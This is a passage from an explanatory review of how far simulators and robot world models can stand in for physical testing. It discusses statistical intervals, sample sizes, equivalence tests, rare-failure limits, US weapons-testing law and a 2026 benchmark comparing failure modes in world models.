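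That comparison leaves out SureSim, which could be used only on the humanoid, and the standard t- and z-tests, which lack the same guarantee. It also averages over all nine methods, so it doesn't show the gain over the best of them. In the push and peg-in-hole tests, the "simulators" were mathematical distributions with no model of the robot. The narrower intervals there came from trying many guesses about the average and the spread, so they are weak evidence of what a realistic simulator would add. With a deliberately biased bank, the average gain was 22.9% with a spread of 60 points, which suggests some intervals widened.

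### What an average leaves out

All these guarantees concern an average over the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose a delivery robot completes 95% of its trips, and 5% of its trips are at night. It could complete 97% of daytime trips but only 57% of night trips. A narrow interval around 95% would be correct but would hide the high failure rate at night. If no one had tested the robot in snow, the interval would also not measure how well it performs there. *Sim2Val*, by Luo and colleagues, says that estimating an average is only one part of validating a system, and that measuring extreme outcomes and testing known kinds of failure are also critical.

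Defenders can answer part of this objection by choosing a better average. Testers can estimate night trips separately, as *Sim2Val* does for intersections and curved roads. They can also count dangerous events, since the share of drives that come within one second of a collision is an average too. *Sim2Val* estimates that share for intersections, using one simulation to predict the results of another that needs more computing. Before the researchers trained a program to improve it, the correlation between the two was 0.43, which would save at most 18% of the tests in the more demanding simulation.

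However, every separate estimate needs its own real trials, and those trials provide less information about rarer events. If 200 paired trials contain no real collision, the testers can't tell whether the simulator predicts collisions well, and they have almost no information for correcting the estimate. *X4Val* leaves extreme outcomes to future work.

New conditions are even harder to handle, because the old correction no longer applies once the streets change or a developer updates the policy. Results from earlier versions can help to train a predictor, but the correction requires new real trials. Defenders can fairly point out that a high correlation across eight policies doesn't cover untested conditions either, and that their method at least requires testers to state which conditions the result covers. This is a good answer for a warehouse owner who wants to know how many parcels an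 arm will drop in a year. It is much weaker for an authority deciding whether to allow a driverless car onto the road, because the failures it most needs to know about may not appear in any of the real trials.

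## The view that simulation cannot replace physical tests before release

Supporters of the strictest view would not release a machine whose failure could injure someone until the machine itself had passed tests in real conditions, however good the simulator's record. They would still let developers use simulation to look for the worst failures when these are too rare to show up in real trials, to choose which physical tests to run, and to explore the conditions between those tests.

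People who hold this view treat simulated failures and passes differently because a false pass is more dangerous than a false failure. If a simulator wrongly shows a driverless car hitting a cyclist, the developer loses some time on a false alarm. If it wrongly shows the car avoiding the cyclist, the car may go on sale and hit a real one. They may therefore delay a release because of a simulated failure, but would never approve one on simulated passes alone.

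### Why a match does not prove a model right

The philosophical case comes from the earth sciences. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) examined models that governments used for decisions such as whether to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They argue that no one can verify such a model, in the sense of showing that it is true. This is a much stronger demand than the DoD's requirement that a program match its specification.

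They argue that proof is possible only in a closed system, where the description contains everything that affects the outcome, as in pure mathematics. Models of nature are open systems. A groundwater model, for example, requires data on how easily water flows through every part of the rock, which no one can measure without digging up the whole site.

"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" uses a promise to illustrate why matching observations doesn't show that a model is correct: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If it rains but the speaker goes out because of a death in the family, the promise was sincere but incomplete. If the speaker does stay home, a friend who concludes that it must be raining commits the logical error of affirming the consequent, since the speaker may be working through a sunny day. Concluding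 that a model is correct because it matches the observations is the same error, since an incorrect model could match them too.

A wrong model can match physical test results if two of its errors cancel out. For example, a simulated car that starts braking later than the real one but brakes harder could stop in the same distance.

| | Real car | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
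| Deceleration | 5.0 m/s² | 5.8 m/s² |
| Stopping distance from 50 km/h | 26.2 m | 26.4 m |
| Stopping distance from 100 km/h | 91.0 m | 86.0 m |

At 50 km/h the two distances almost agree, and any number of further tests at that speed would seem to confirm the simulator. At 100 km/h the real car needs 5 metres more to stop than the simulator predicts. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful comparisons make a model more likely to be right, especially if numerous and varied, but point out that modellers often can't tell whether errors have cancelled. In this example engineers could measure the delay and the braking force separately, but a video model gives no separate value for either.

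Oreskes and colleagues also distrust the common practice in hydrology of tuning a model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. The test usually shows a mismatch, so the hydrologists adjust the model again, and the test data become part of the tuning. A developer who retrains a world model every time its predictions don't match a real robot's behavior has the same problem.

A model that fits past data may still fail later. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked earlier predictions, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Predictions about robot arms are easier to check, because testers can repeat a 30-second task hundreds of times, while a forecast for a particular site has only one outcome.

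This argument applies to physical tests too, so it doesn't show that a release decision needs them. A hundred safe stops on a track don't prove that the next one will be safe, and Oreskes and colleagues say that no general claim about the natural world can be certain. Where public safety is at stake, they ask modellers to show how closely the model matches the world and where it stops matching. Many people who favour credibility assessments would agree with that request. The strictest view needs a further reason, which is that physical tests can reveal things that simulation can't.

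### Hazards that nobody thought to simulate

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) that even with a highly accurate simulator, developers still need to know which situations to simulate. He writes, "If you don't know what edge cases to simulate, your system won't be safe."

A developer who has never thought about lorries that carry traffic lights to a building site won't simulate one, even though the simulator might be able to show it perfectly. A test car on a real road may still come up behind such a lorry. A world model could also generate a scene that no one planned, but it is trained on recordings, so it is unlikely to produce a hazard that the recordings don't contain.

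In the same post, Koopman still calls it "common, and generally desirable" to use simulation in place of road driving. His argument supports the reasoning behind the strict view, but not necessarily the rule that simulation cannot replace physical tests before release.

It also supports some physical tests more than others. On a test track, engineers choose the situations, so a hazard they overlooked in the simulator will probably be missing from the track too. A track test can still expose unknown properties of the machine, such as a camera that fails in low sun, because it uses the real camera, including any faults no one modelled. Finding unknown situations takes a lot of driving on public roads. If a hazard turns up on average once in a million kilometres, a road test of 100,000 kilometres has about a 10% chance of encountering it. The 700,000 kilometres that Baidu drives with each new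 version would have about a 50% chance.

After Waymo's robotaxis ran into trouble in San Francisco, Yoshida proposed mock emergency drills in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, because she thinks companies need to go beyond today's digital twins (computer models of particular equipment or places). A drill can show how cars and people react together, but like a track test, it can only cover situations that someone has thought of.

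### The American law on weapons tests

The law closest to this view is section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code. It requires a major weapons programme to complete an initial operational test of whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat before going beyond its first small production runs. An assessment "based exclusively on" computer modelling, simulation or programme documents doesn't count as this test. The Pentagon's director of operational testing must approve the test plan and report the results to Congress before full production begins.

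The word "exclusively" allows simulation alongside physical trials, and the F-35 fighter's operational test included both. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) likewise calls simulation "not a substitute for operational testing", but recommends it for designing the tests and helping to evaluate the results.

The members of Congress who negotiated the defence act for fiscal 2019 were concerned that some programmes were replacing real-world tests with models that no one had verified, validated and accredited, according to the text on Wifcon, a website about government contracts.

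The wording of section 4171 has not changed, but a law of December 2025, printed as a note to it in the US Code, exempts programmes "relating to software and covered hardware" from the initial operational test if they began after the law took effect. It also exempts any others that the Secretary of Defense designates. The exception could cover many autonomous weapons, since their behaviour depends on software.

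Exempt programmes still have to collect data from tests and from equipment in use, with digital twins as a supplement. The testing director can see all the raw data but can't require a particular test plan. So Congress has not declared simulation an adequate replacement for physical testing, but the ban on simulation-only assessments applies to the initial operational test, which these programmes no longer have to hold. A Senate bill for fiscal 2027, available on Bill Sponsor, would limit the automatic exemption to programmes that use a special procedure for buying software.

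Enforcement has weakened as well. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. In 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the testing director's office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though staffing later recovered to 45. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route, and its staff warned that the armed forces could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. The auditors did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault.

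### Adequate for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) replies directly to Oreskes and colleagues in *Model Evaluation*. She agrees that a model's past success doesn't guarantee future success, but she thinks modellers should ask whether a model is good enough for a particular purpose. She considers it usually a mistake to test whether a model is true, because modellers simplify deliberately and so normally know from the start that it isn't.

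Climate scientists, for example, gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other quantities (*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, 2022).

Parker distinguishes a model that gives one right answer from a reliable one. If a world model picks the better of two robot policies once, it was adequate on that occasion, perhaps by luck. To be adequate for a type of use, it has to be very likely to succeed whenever a certain kind of user applies it in a certain way under certain circumstances. Her example is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will rise dangerously within 48 hours. The same model could fail if the climate changed, or if other forecasters estimated the starting conditions differently.

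On this account, release is one more purpose for which a simulator could in principle be adequate. But the account is demanding, because a world model's good record at ranking policies may have little to do with whether the best one is safe to sell.

Oreskes and colleagues had already criticised this kind of standard. Some scientists working on Yucca Mountain proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate, and they ask who decides which errors are acceptable. Parker's definition doesn't settle that, because a regulator still has to decide what probability counts as "very likely".

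Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data when one group produces it and another uses it. A company that sells a general-purpose world model to robot makers is in a similar position, since it can't know every decision its customers will base on the model. The customers would have to check the model themselves.

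### Physical tests are samples too

A physical test covers only the conditions on the day it is run, and parts of it are often artificial. A foam dummy on a closed track, for example, is itself a model of a pedestrian, so testers have to show that a car's sensors respond to it as they would to a person.

Some faults are also easier to find without driving. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) describe feeding a system random combinations of valid and invalid inputs, such as corrupted laser sensor data. They report that this commonly finds defects that extensive field testing has missed, including basic design faults. A developer who relied on road tests alone would probably release a system with some of those defects.

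For driverless cars, the amount of road testing needed is also a serious obstacle. Wagner, Groh and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, explain that manufacturers of driver-assistance systems use simulation early and test on real roads last. That works because these systems handle a limited range of situations and the driver can take over. For automated driving, they cite an estimate of 5 billion kilometres of road tests. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take about 114 years to cover that distance, and might still not encounter every situation.

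Wagner and colleagues agree with the strict view that no one can validate a whole simulation, so they validate it in small areas. They record a real drive, run the same driving software through a simulation of it, and check whether the software behaves as it did on the road. If it does, they use the simulator for slight variations of that drive.

One of their recordings shows why the check is necessary. Another car cut in front of the test car at 100 km/h and then braked. The test car's sensors placed it about 1.4 metres too far away. A simulation that used the other car's true position would give the software more accurate information than it had on the road, and the software might then react differently. The simulator therefore has to reproduce the sensors' error in order to reproduce the drive.

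### Tests that no one can run

Some physical tests would be unethical, such as sending a child in front of a moving car to see whether it stops. Others are illegal, too expensive or politically unacceptable, which is why the United States relies partly on simulation to judge its nuclear weapons. *simulation and adequacy for purpose* (2022) points out that scientists often turn to large simulations because they can't use ordinary experiments, so the evidence for checking the simulation is scarce too. It proposes using a suitable collection of models when no single one is good enough, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes.

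A supporter of the strict view can answer that no one should release a machine where it might face a serious hazard it can't be tested against. This is a reasonable rule for a warehouse robot, because the owner can keep people out of the area. But it would keep driverless cars, even any that were safer than human drivers, off nearly every street with children.

Some tests combine the two methods. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-driving cars learn about road hazards through augmented reality* describes a test in which a real car drives on a track while a computer adds virtual traffic. The tyres and brakes are real, and a virtual lorry can't hurt anyone. But the computer sends the car the lorry's position, so the test doesn't show whether the car's camera would have detected it.

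### What remains in dispute

Nearly everyone in this debate supports using simulation and also running a dangerous machine in the real world before release. They disagree about how far physical test results apply to untested conditions. If a car stops safely on a wet track at 40 and 60 km/h, most engineers would trust a validated simulator at 50. They would be less willing to trust the simulator for a person lying in the road if every physical test used a standing dummy. The unknown-hazard argument is a good reason to require some physical trials of the finished machine, but a much weaker reason to ignore simulated evidence about a known hazard that no one can test safely.

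Frequent software updates make the strict rule expensive to follow. Taken literally, it requires new physical tests for every version, because a small change can alter how a car reacts in situations that its developers didn't mean to affect. A developer who releases an update every month would want to repeat only the physical tests that the change could plausibly affect and simulate the rest. But to choose those tests, the developer has to predict what the change will do, and that prediction may itself come from the simulator.

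Both sides must decide how to handle hazards that appear only after release. A company can start with a few cars, slow speeds and a safety driver, then expand as the record grows. This produces evidence that no simulator or track could provide, but some of the physical testing then happens among people who never agreed to take part.

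## How many real trials a validation needs

The number of real trials a validation needs depends on what the developer wants to claim. About 50 trials can show how far a simulator's success rate is from the real one for a single policy. Several hundred trials spread over six policies can still leave it unclear how well the simulator would rank other policies. A company would need hundreds of millions of miles to show by driving alone that a self-driving car kills no more people per mile than human drivers.

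### The average gap for one policy

The simplest claim is that a policy's simulated success rate differs from its real one by a known amount. A tester runs $n$ paired trials and subtracts the simulated outcome from the real one in each pair. If these differences have variance $V$, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap extends $1.96\sqrt{V/n}$ to either side. Setting this equal to the largest acceptable margin of error $m$ and solving for $n$ gives

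$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,V}{m^2} \approx \frac{3.84\,V}{m^2}$$

Simulator A, the imaginary simulator whose outcomes matched reality in 86% of pairs, has a variance of 0.13. Measuring its gap to within 10 percentage points takes 50 pairs, and measuring it to within 5 points takes 200, because halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs needed. At 2.4 minutes of human work per real trial, 200 pairs take eight hours.

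| | Variance of the difference | Pairs for a 10-point margin | Pairs for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 0.13 | 50 | 200 |
| Simulator B | 0.25 | 96 | 384 |
| SureSim, tomato policy | 0.054 | 21 | 83 |
| SureSim, $\pi_0$ with four starting positions | 0.090 | 35 | 139 |
| SureSim, $\pi_0$ without the hardest position | 0.029 | 12 | 45 |

The last three rows use variances that Badithela and colleagues measured on their robot arm. Partial credit and averaging over many simulated runs make these variances lower than the pass-or-fail figures for the imaginary simulators. Each pair in the tomato row averages five real runs with the same object, so 83 pairs would require 415 real runs.

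The last row needs the fewest pairs because the policy nearly always succeeded. Simulation saved no real trials in that test, so a simulator can be easy to check for average error even when it doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed. With the 60 pairs in that test, the formula gives a real score 5.1 points above the simulated one, give or take 4.3. With all four starting positions, the measured gap was 0.5 points, but the margin was 7.6, so the true gap could be as large as 8 points.

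The tester must estimate $V$ in advance, usually from a small pilot, and the formula is unreliable when there are few pairs or when nearly all the differences are zero. Chen and Weng describe a stricter alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a valid margin for any number of trials and any pattern of outcomes. For paired differences, which lie between −1 and 1, it requires 738 pairs for a 10-point margin. Betting methods give the same guarantee, usually with far fewer pairs, and unlike the simple formula, they don't require the tester to fix the number of pairs beforehand.

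All these figures are for one policy. A team that wants a 5-point margin for each of eight policies needs 1,600 pairs in total at a variance of 0.13. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, gives similar figures for a single success rate. If a policy succeeds half the time, 10 runs of a task leave a margin of about 30 points, and 100 runs leave about 10. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 runs per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than 10 points. That minimum is too low, because the difference between two success rates measured over 100 runs each has a margin of about 14 points.

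### Correlation across several policies

For a claim about ranking, the sample size is the number of policies. More trials make each policy's success rate more certain, but they don't show how the simulator would treat a policy that nobody has tested. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ measured over $K$ policies. The tester converts $r$ to a new scale, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts both ends back:

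$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{K-3}}$$

The table applies this to a made-up result and three world models: Tu and colleagues' HF-WM, Yin and colleagues' PlayWorld, and the model in *PrimeSim* (2026). *PrimeSim* used a physics-based simulator as the reference environment.

| | Policies | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up result | 4 | 0.95 | −0.13 to 0.999 |
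| HF-WM | 6 | 0.983 | 0.85 to 0.998 |
| PrimeSim | 8 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| PlayWorld | 18 | 0.877 | 0.69 to 0.95 |

With only four policies, a correlation of 0.95 has a confidence interval that includes zero. If simulated and real success rates were unrelated, a correlation at least that high would turn up by chance about once in 40 tests. HF-WM's correlation is higher than PlayWorld's, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the two figures alone don't show that HF-WM is the better evaluator.

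Validations often use very few policies. *WorldFailBench* (2026) calculates real-robot correlations over four versions of a policy per task, *Compression Forcing* (2026) compares simulated and real success rates for four policies, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses three. With three policies, $K-3$ is zero, so Fisher's formula gives no confidence interval. Even if simulated and real success rates were unrelated, a test with three policies would produce a correlation of at least 0.95 about one time in ten.

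Plotting more points from the same policies doesn't help. *Physical Canvas* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.885 over four tasks. For each task, it compares three policies in three batches of 20 scenes, which gives nine points. With nine different policies, that correlation would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.98. Three policies measured three times each provide less evidence than nine different policies would about how the world model would rank a new one.

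#### Why unequal policies raise the correlation

Correlation compares the simulator's errors with the differences between the policies. Suppose the real success rates have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $\sigma_s$, and the simulator adds unrelated errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The correlation is then about

$$r = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and the policies' real rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.97. If the real rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.71, even though the simulator is just as accurate.

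*PrimeSim* uses eight policies chosen to differ clearly in ability, with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953, also against a simulator, over checkpoints saved every 250 rounds of one policy's training. The earliest checkpoints probably fail most of the time, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

Weak policies are still worth including because they show when a world model lets every policy succeed. But a high correlation can hide large errors on the strongest policies. In the *PrimeSim* test, a second world model had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three strongest policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points.

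#### Errors in the success rates themselves

Each success rate also contains sampling error, which usually lowers the correlation and makes it vary from one test to the next. Suppose a world model is perfect, and the policies' true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy, the numbers used for PlayWorld, the measured correlation would typically be about 0.91. PlayWorld's 0.877 may therefore be close to the best result possible with so few runs. With 5 real and 11 simulated runs, scored pass or fail, the perfect model's correlation would typically be only about 0.70.

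Adding simulated runs removes only part of this error. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) increased the number of simulated starting positions to 200, and the confidence intervals became much narrower and the correlations stabilized. In the perfect world model example, unlimited simulated runs would raise the typical correlation only from 0.91 to 0.93. The remaining shortfall from 1 comes from having only 20 real runs per policy.

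Fisher's interval doesn't separate sampling error from the world model's mistakes. It also treats the policies as a random sample from a larger group, which is doubtful when developers choose them by hand. Even setting these problems aside, with a measured correlation of 0.95, it would take 11 policies to rule out a value below 0.8, and 33 to rule out a value below 0.9. At 20 real runs per policy, 33 policies take 660 runs.

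### Showing that two results agree

Finding no statistically significant difference between a simulator and reality does not show that they match. The usual test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data clearly contradict it. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, object that such a test is more likely to approve a model when the test has low power, meaning little chance of detecting a real difference. A model can then be "spuriously validated when data are too few" (Robinson 2019, *Testing Simulation Models Using Frequentist Statistics*).

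Simulator A overstates the success rate by 10 points. The usual test would miss this about 86% of the time with 10 paired trials, half the time with 50, and only about 2.5% of the time with 200. A developer who wanted approval would therefore do best to run as few trials as possible. But with 100,000 pairs, the test would probably reject an excellent simulator over a half-point gap that makes no difference to any decision.

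Robinson and Froese recommend an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the model is unacceptable. The tester chooses a margin $m$ and then tries to reject two claims: that the real rate exceeds the simulated one by at least $m$, and that it falls short by at least $m$. The simulator passes only if the tester can reject both. This procedure, called two one-sided tests, is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap between the two rates lies between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% risk of error.

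Proving agreement takes more trials than measuring the gap, because running too few now counts against the simulator. With 20 pairs and a variance of 0.13, the 90% interval extends about 13 points to either side, so no simulator could pass with a 10-point margin.

| True average gap | Margin | Pairs for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 points | 112 |
| 5 points | 10 points | 322 |
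| 0 points | 5 points | 446 |

Fifty pairs are enough to measure a gap to within 10 points, but with that many, a simulator with no average gap would pass the 10-point equivalence test only a quarter of the time. The developer of a good simulator therefore has a reason to run more trials.

Equivalence tests are already in use for factory simulations. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) tests models that AI agents built against reference models written by the researchers. Throughput has to agree within 5% and waiting times within 15%. The researchers set the criterion so that a correct model would pass at least 95% of the time, and ran each model 100 times. This was practical because the reference was also a simulation. If the reference were a real robot arm, someone would have to put the objects back for half of the runs.

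A simulator whose errors cancel out can still pass a test that compares only averages. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* (2005) therefore also checks whether individual predictions resemble individual observations. This second check matters to a developer who wants to know which starting positions are difficult as well as how often the policy succeeds overall. But when outcomes depend heavily on chance, even a perfect simulator could fail a strict test of individual predictions.

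### Failures too rare to observe

None of these methods works well when the event of interest almost never happens. If a policy completes every one of $n$ trials, its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate could be higher. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

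$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 20 perfect trials, a robot arm could still fail about 15% of the time. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs 3,000 perfect trials, which take 120 hours at 2.4 minutes each. If one attempt fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials instead.

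Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. This would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

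Baidu says it drives 700,000 kilometres with each new version. By the same rule, if no dangerous situation occurs over that distance, such situations probably occur less than once in about 233,000 kilometres. This is useful evidence about common faults, but the distance is too short to estimate the rate of deaths, which occur about once in 148 million kilometres on American roads.

The calculation assumes that the risk per mile is constant and that miles are independent. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break both assumptions. A company that updates its cars every month can't simply add up the miles from all the versions. Zhao and colleagues also discuss conservative Bayesian inference, which combines the miles with limited prior evidence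 about the car and reports the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with both. This can reduce the mileage needed if the prior evidence is sound. If that evidence came from a simulator, someone would first have to validate the simulator.

Simulation doesn't remove the need for those miles, because checking a simulated death rate directly against reality takes as many real miles as measuring the rate without a simulator.

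### Accelerated testing

One way around this is to test dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in ordinary driving, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the car fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of $f(x)P(x)$ over all situations. The tester draws $n$ situations from a different distribution $Q$, which favours the dangerous ones, and weights each result:

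$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those cases. If this is the only hazard, the true collision rate is 1 in 100,000 trips. Ordinary testing would need about 10 million trips to produce 100 collisions. A tester who simulates only the trips where a pedestrian steps out needs about 1,000 runs to produce the same number. Each run is weighted by 1/10,000, the chance that a pedestrian steps out, so 100 collisions in 1,000 runs give the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

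Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) automated the search for such situations in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They taught the virtual vehicles around the car under test to make dangerous manoeuvres, training them mainly on the rare moments when such a manoeuvre could matter. They then weighted the results by how likely the manoeuvres were in ordinary traffic. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also ran a real car on a test track among the virtual vehicles.

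The speed-up depends on knowing $P$. If pedestrians actually step out on one trip in 5,000, the weights are half what they should be, and so is the estimated collision rate. Badithela and colleagues warn that the real distribution of driving environments is hard to model and that errors in the model can bias the guarantees.

Zhao and colleagues find that neither testing chosen scenarios nor accumulating miles is always better. Scenario testing tends to find many faults, but a list of faults doesn't show how often the car will fail. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred such faults could improve safety less than fixing one that appears every five years. To estimate the remaining risk, testers also need to know how often each kind of scenario occurs, which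 is again $P$.

Importance sampling also can't find a failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Suppose low sun blinds the real car's camera on one trip in 50,000, and the car crashes every time, but the simulator doesn't reproduce the glare. In the simulator, $f(x)$ is 0 on all those trips, so they add nothing to the estimate, whatever their weight. The estimate stays near 1 in 100,000 even after a billion runs, while the true rate is 3 in 100,000.

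The method can still save real trials if testers recreate the dangerous situations on a track. In the pedestrian example, about 384 physical runs with a dummy would measure the 10% collision rate to within 3 points, which could replace millions of kilometres of driving while waiting for pedestrians to step out. This works only for hazards that someone has identified. For all others, the rule of three still determines how much real-world testing is needed.

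### What would settle the numbers

Robot developers could settle much of the dispute with one large experiment. Several laboratories could run 30 policies, many similar in quality, for 200 paired trials each. The 6,000 real trials would take 240 hours at 2.4 minutes each. Researchers could then repeatedly draw small subsets, such as six policies with 20 trials each, and count how often a subset led to the same conclusion as the full data. If the subsets nearly always did, the small studies that developers publish now would be more convincing than their wide intervals suggest.

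The experiment would also show whether the variance of the paired difference is similar across tasks. If it is, a regulator could set a standard number of trials for each margin. The results from Badithela and colleagues suggest it isn't, since dropping a single starting position cut the variance for $\pi_0$ from 0.090 to 0.029. If the variance does differ across tasks, each developer would need a pilot study to decide how many trials to run.

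Rare failures need a different kind of evidence, such as a record of correct predictions. A company could publish its simulator's predicted collision rates before releasing a new version of its driving software, then compare them with the actual rates on the road. It could check the predictions for minor collisions long before those for deaths. If minor collisions happen once in 100,000 miles, 10 million miles would produce about 100 of them, enough to measure the rate to within 20%. A series of correct predictions would be good evidence that the simulator predicts minor collisions well, but not necessarily fatal crashes, which may have other causes.

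## Whether agreement holds beyond the conditions that were checked

Even a validation with thousands of trials covers only the policies, scenes and settings that the testers chose. Developers usually want to use the environment for something slightly different, such as the next version of a policy, a bottle lying at another angle, or a video generator setting that uses less compute. Experiments from 2026 show that world models can produce wrong results after changes this small.

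### How and where policies fail

*WorldFailBench* tests whether policies fail in seven world models the same way they do in a reference environment. In one example, a robot has to put a cloth in a basket. In the reference environment it drops the cloth, but in the world model's video it tries to pick up the basket. Both attempts count as failures, so the success rates agree. A developer who relied on the video would work on how the policy chooses its target, even though the problem is its grip.

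Most of the tests use RoboTwin, a physics-based simulator of a two-armed robot, as the reference. Five policies each attempted 20 tasks there 50 times, for a total of 5,000 runs. The researchers further trained every world model on the same expert data, so all of them had already been trained on this setting. They then ran the same policies in each world model from the same starting images.

They also ran the policies a second time in RoboTwin itself, from the same starting scenes. The two sets of simulator runs differ only by chance, so their agreement shows roughly how well a perfect world model would do.

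Experts labelled each failure by type and by stage. A planning failure is a wrong choice of target or order, such as closing a cabinet before putting the object in. An execution failure is a correct choice carried out badly, such as closing the gripper beside a mug's handle. The stage is the step at which the attempt went irreversibly wrong, such as grasping or placing. The first three columns below give correlations with the reference across the five policies, calculated within each task and then averaged. The last three show how often each world model correctly predicted which of two similar scenes was harder for the policy.

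| | Success rate | Failure type | Failure stage | Harder position | Harder angle | Harder size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, repeated | 0.942 | 0.814 | 0.903 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.402 | 0.052 | 56% | 31% | 29% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 0.239 | −0.004 | 49% | 59% | 42% |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.191 | 0.095 | 61% | 36% | 76% |
| A2World | 0.043 | 0.134 | −0.061 | 69% | 41% | 46% |
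| BWM | 0.039 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 69% | 26% | 36% |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | 0.023 | −0.046 | 58% | 32% | 39% |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.102 | −0.123 | 60% | 32% | 36% |

DW05 has the highest success-rate correlation, at 0.597, but its correlation for failure stages is only 0.052. It therefore gives some indication of which policies succeed more often on a task, but almost no indication of the step at which each policy tends to fail.

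Even 0.597 is far below the correlations above 0.9 that several developers report for their own world models. Part of the difference arises because those developers mostly averaged each policy's results over many tasks before comparing policies, which evens out errors on single tasks. But the repeated simulator reached 0.942 by the stricter method, so chance explains little of DW05's shortfall.

The world models' rates of planning and execution failures were also wrong, by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for the repeated simulator. In one task, a robot has to line up three blocks by size. With a policy called FastWAM, 66% of attempts in the simulator failed at grasping the smallest block and 16% failed at placing a block. In DreamDojo, 6% failed at that grasp and 46% at placing. The same shift appeared with all five policies, so a developer using DreamDojo would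 have worked on the wrong step with any of them.

The time limit probably explains few of the policies' failures in the world models. When the researchers extended 3,500 failed attempts that had reached the limit, only 17 then succeeded.

### Where success turns into failure

The last three columns of the table come from a test of failure boundaries, meaning small changes to a scene that turn a policy's success into failure. The researchers started from scenes in which a policy had succeeded and changed the position, angle or size of one object in steps. They ran the policy ten times at each step and looked for pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They picked 60 such pairs, 20 for each kind of change.

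Some of these gaps could have been due to chance, since each rate came from only ten runs. The researchers therefore kept the list of pairs unchanged, ran the policy ten more times in each scene, and used only the new results for the comparison. They also ran the policy ten times per scene in each world model.

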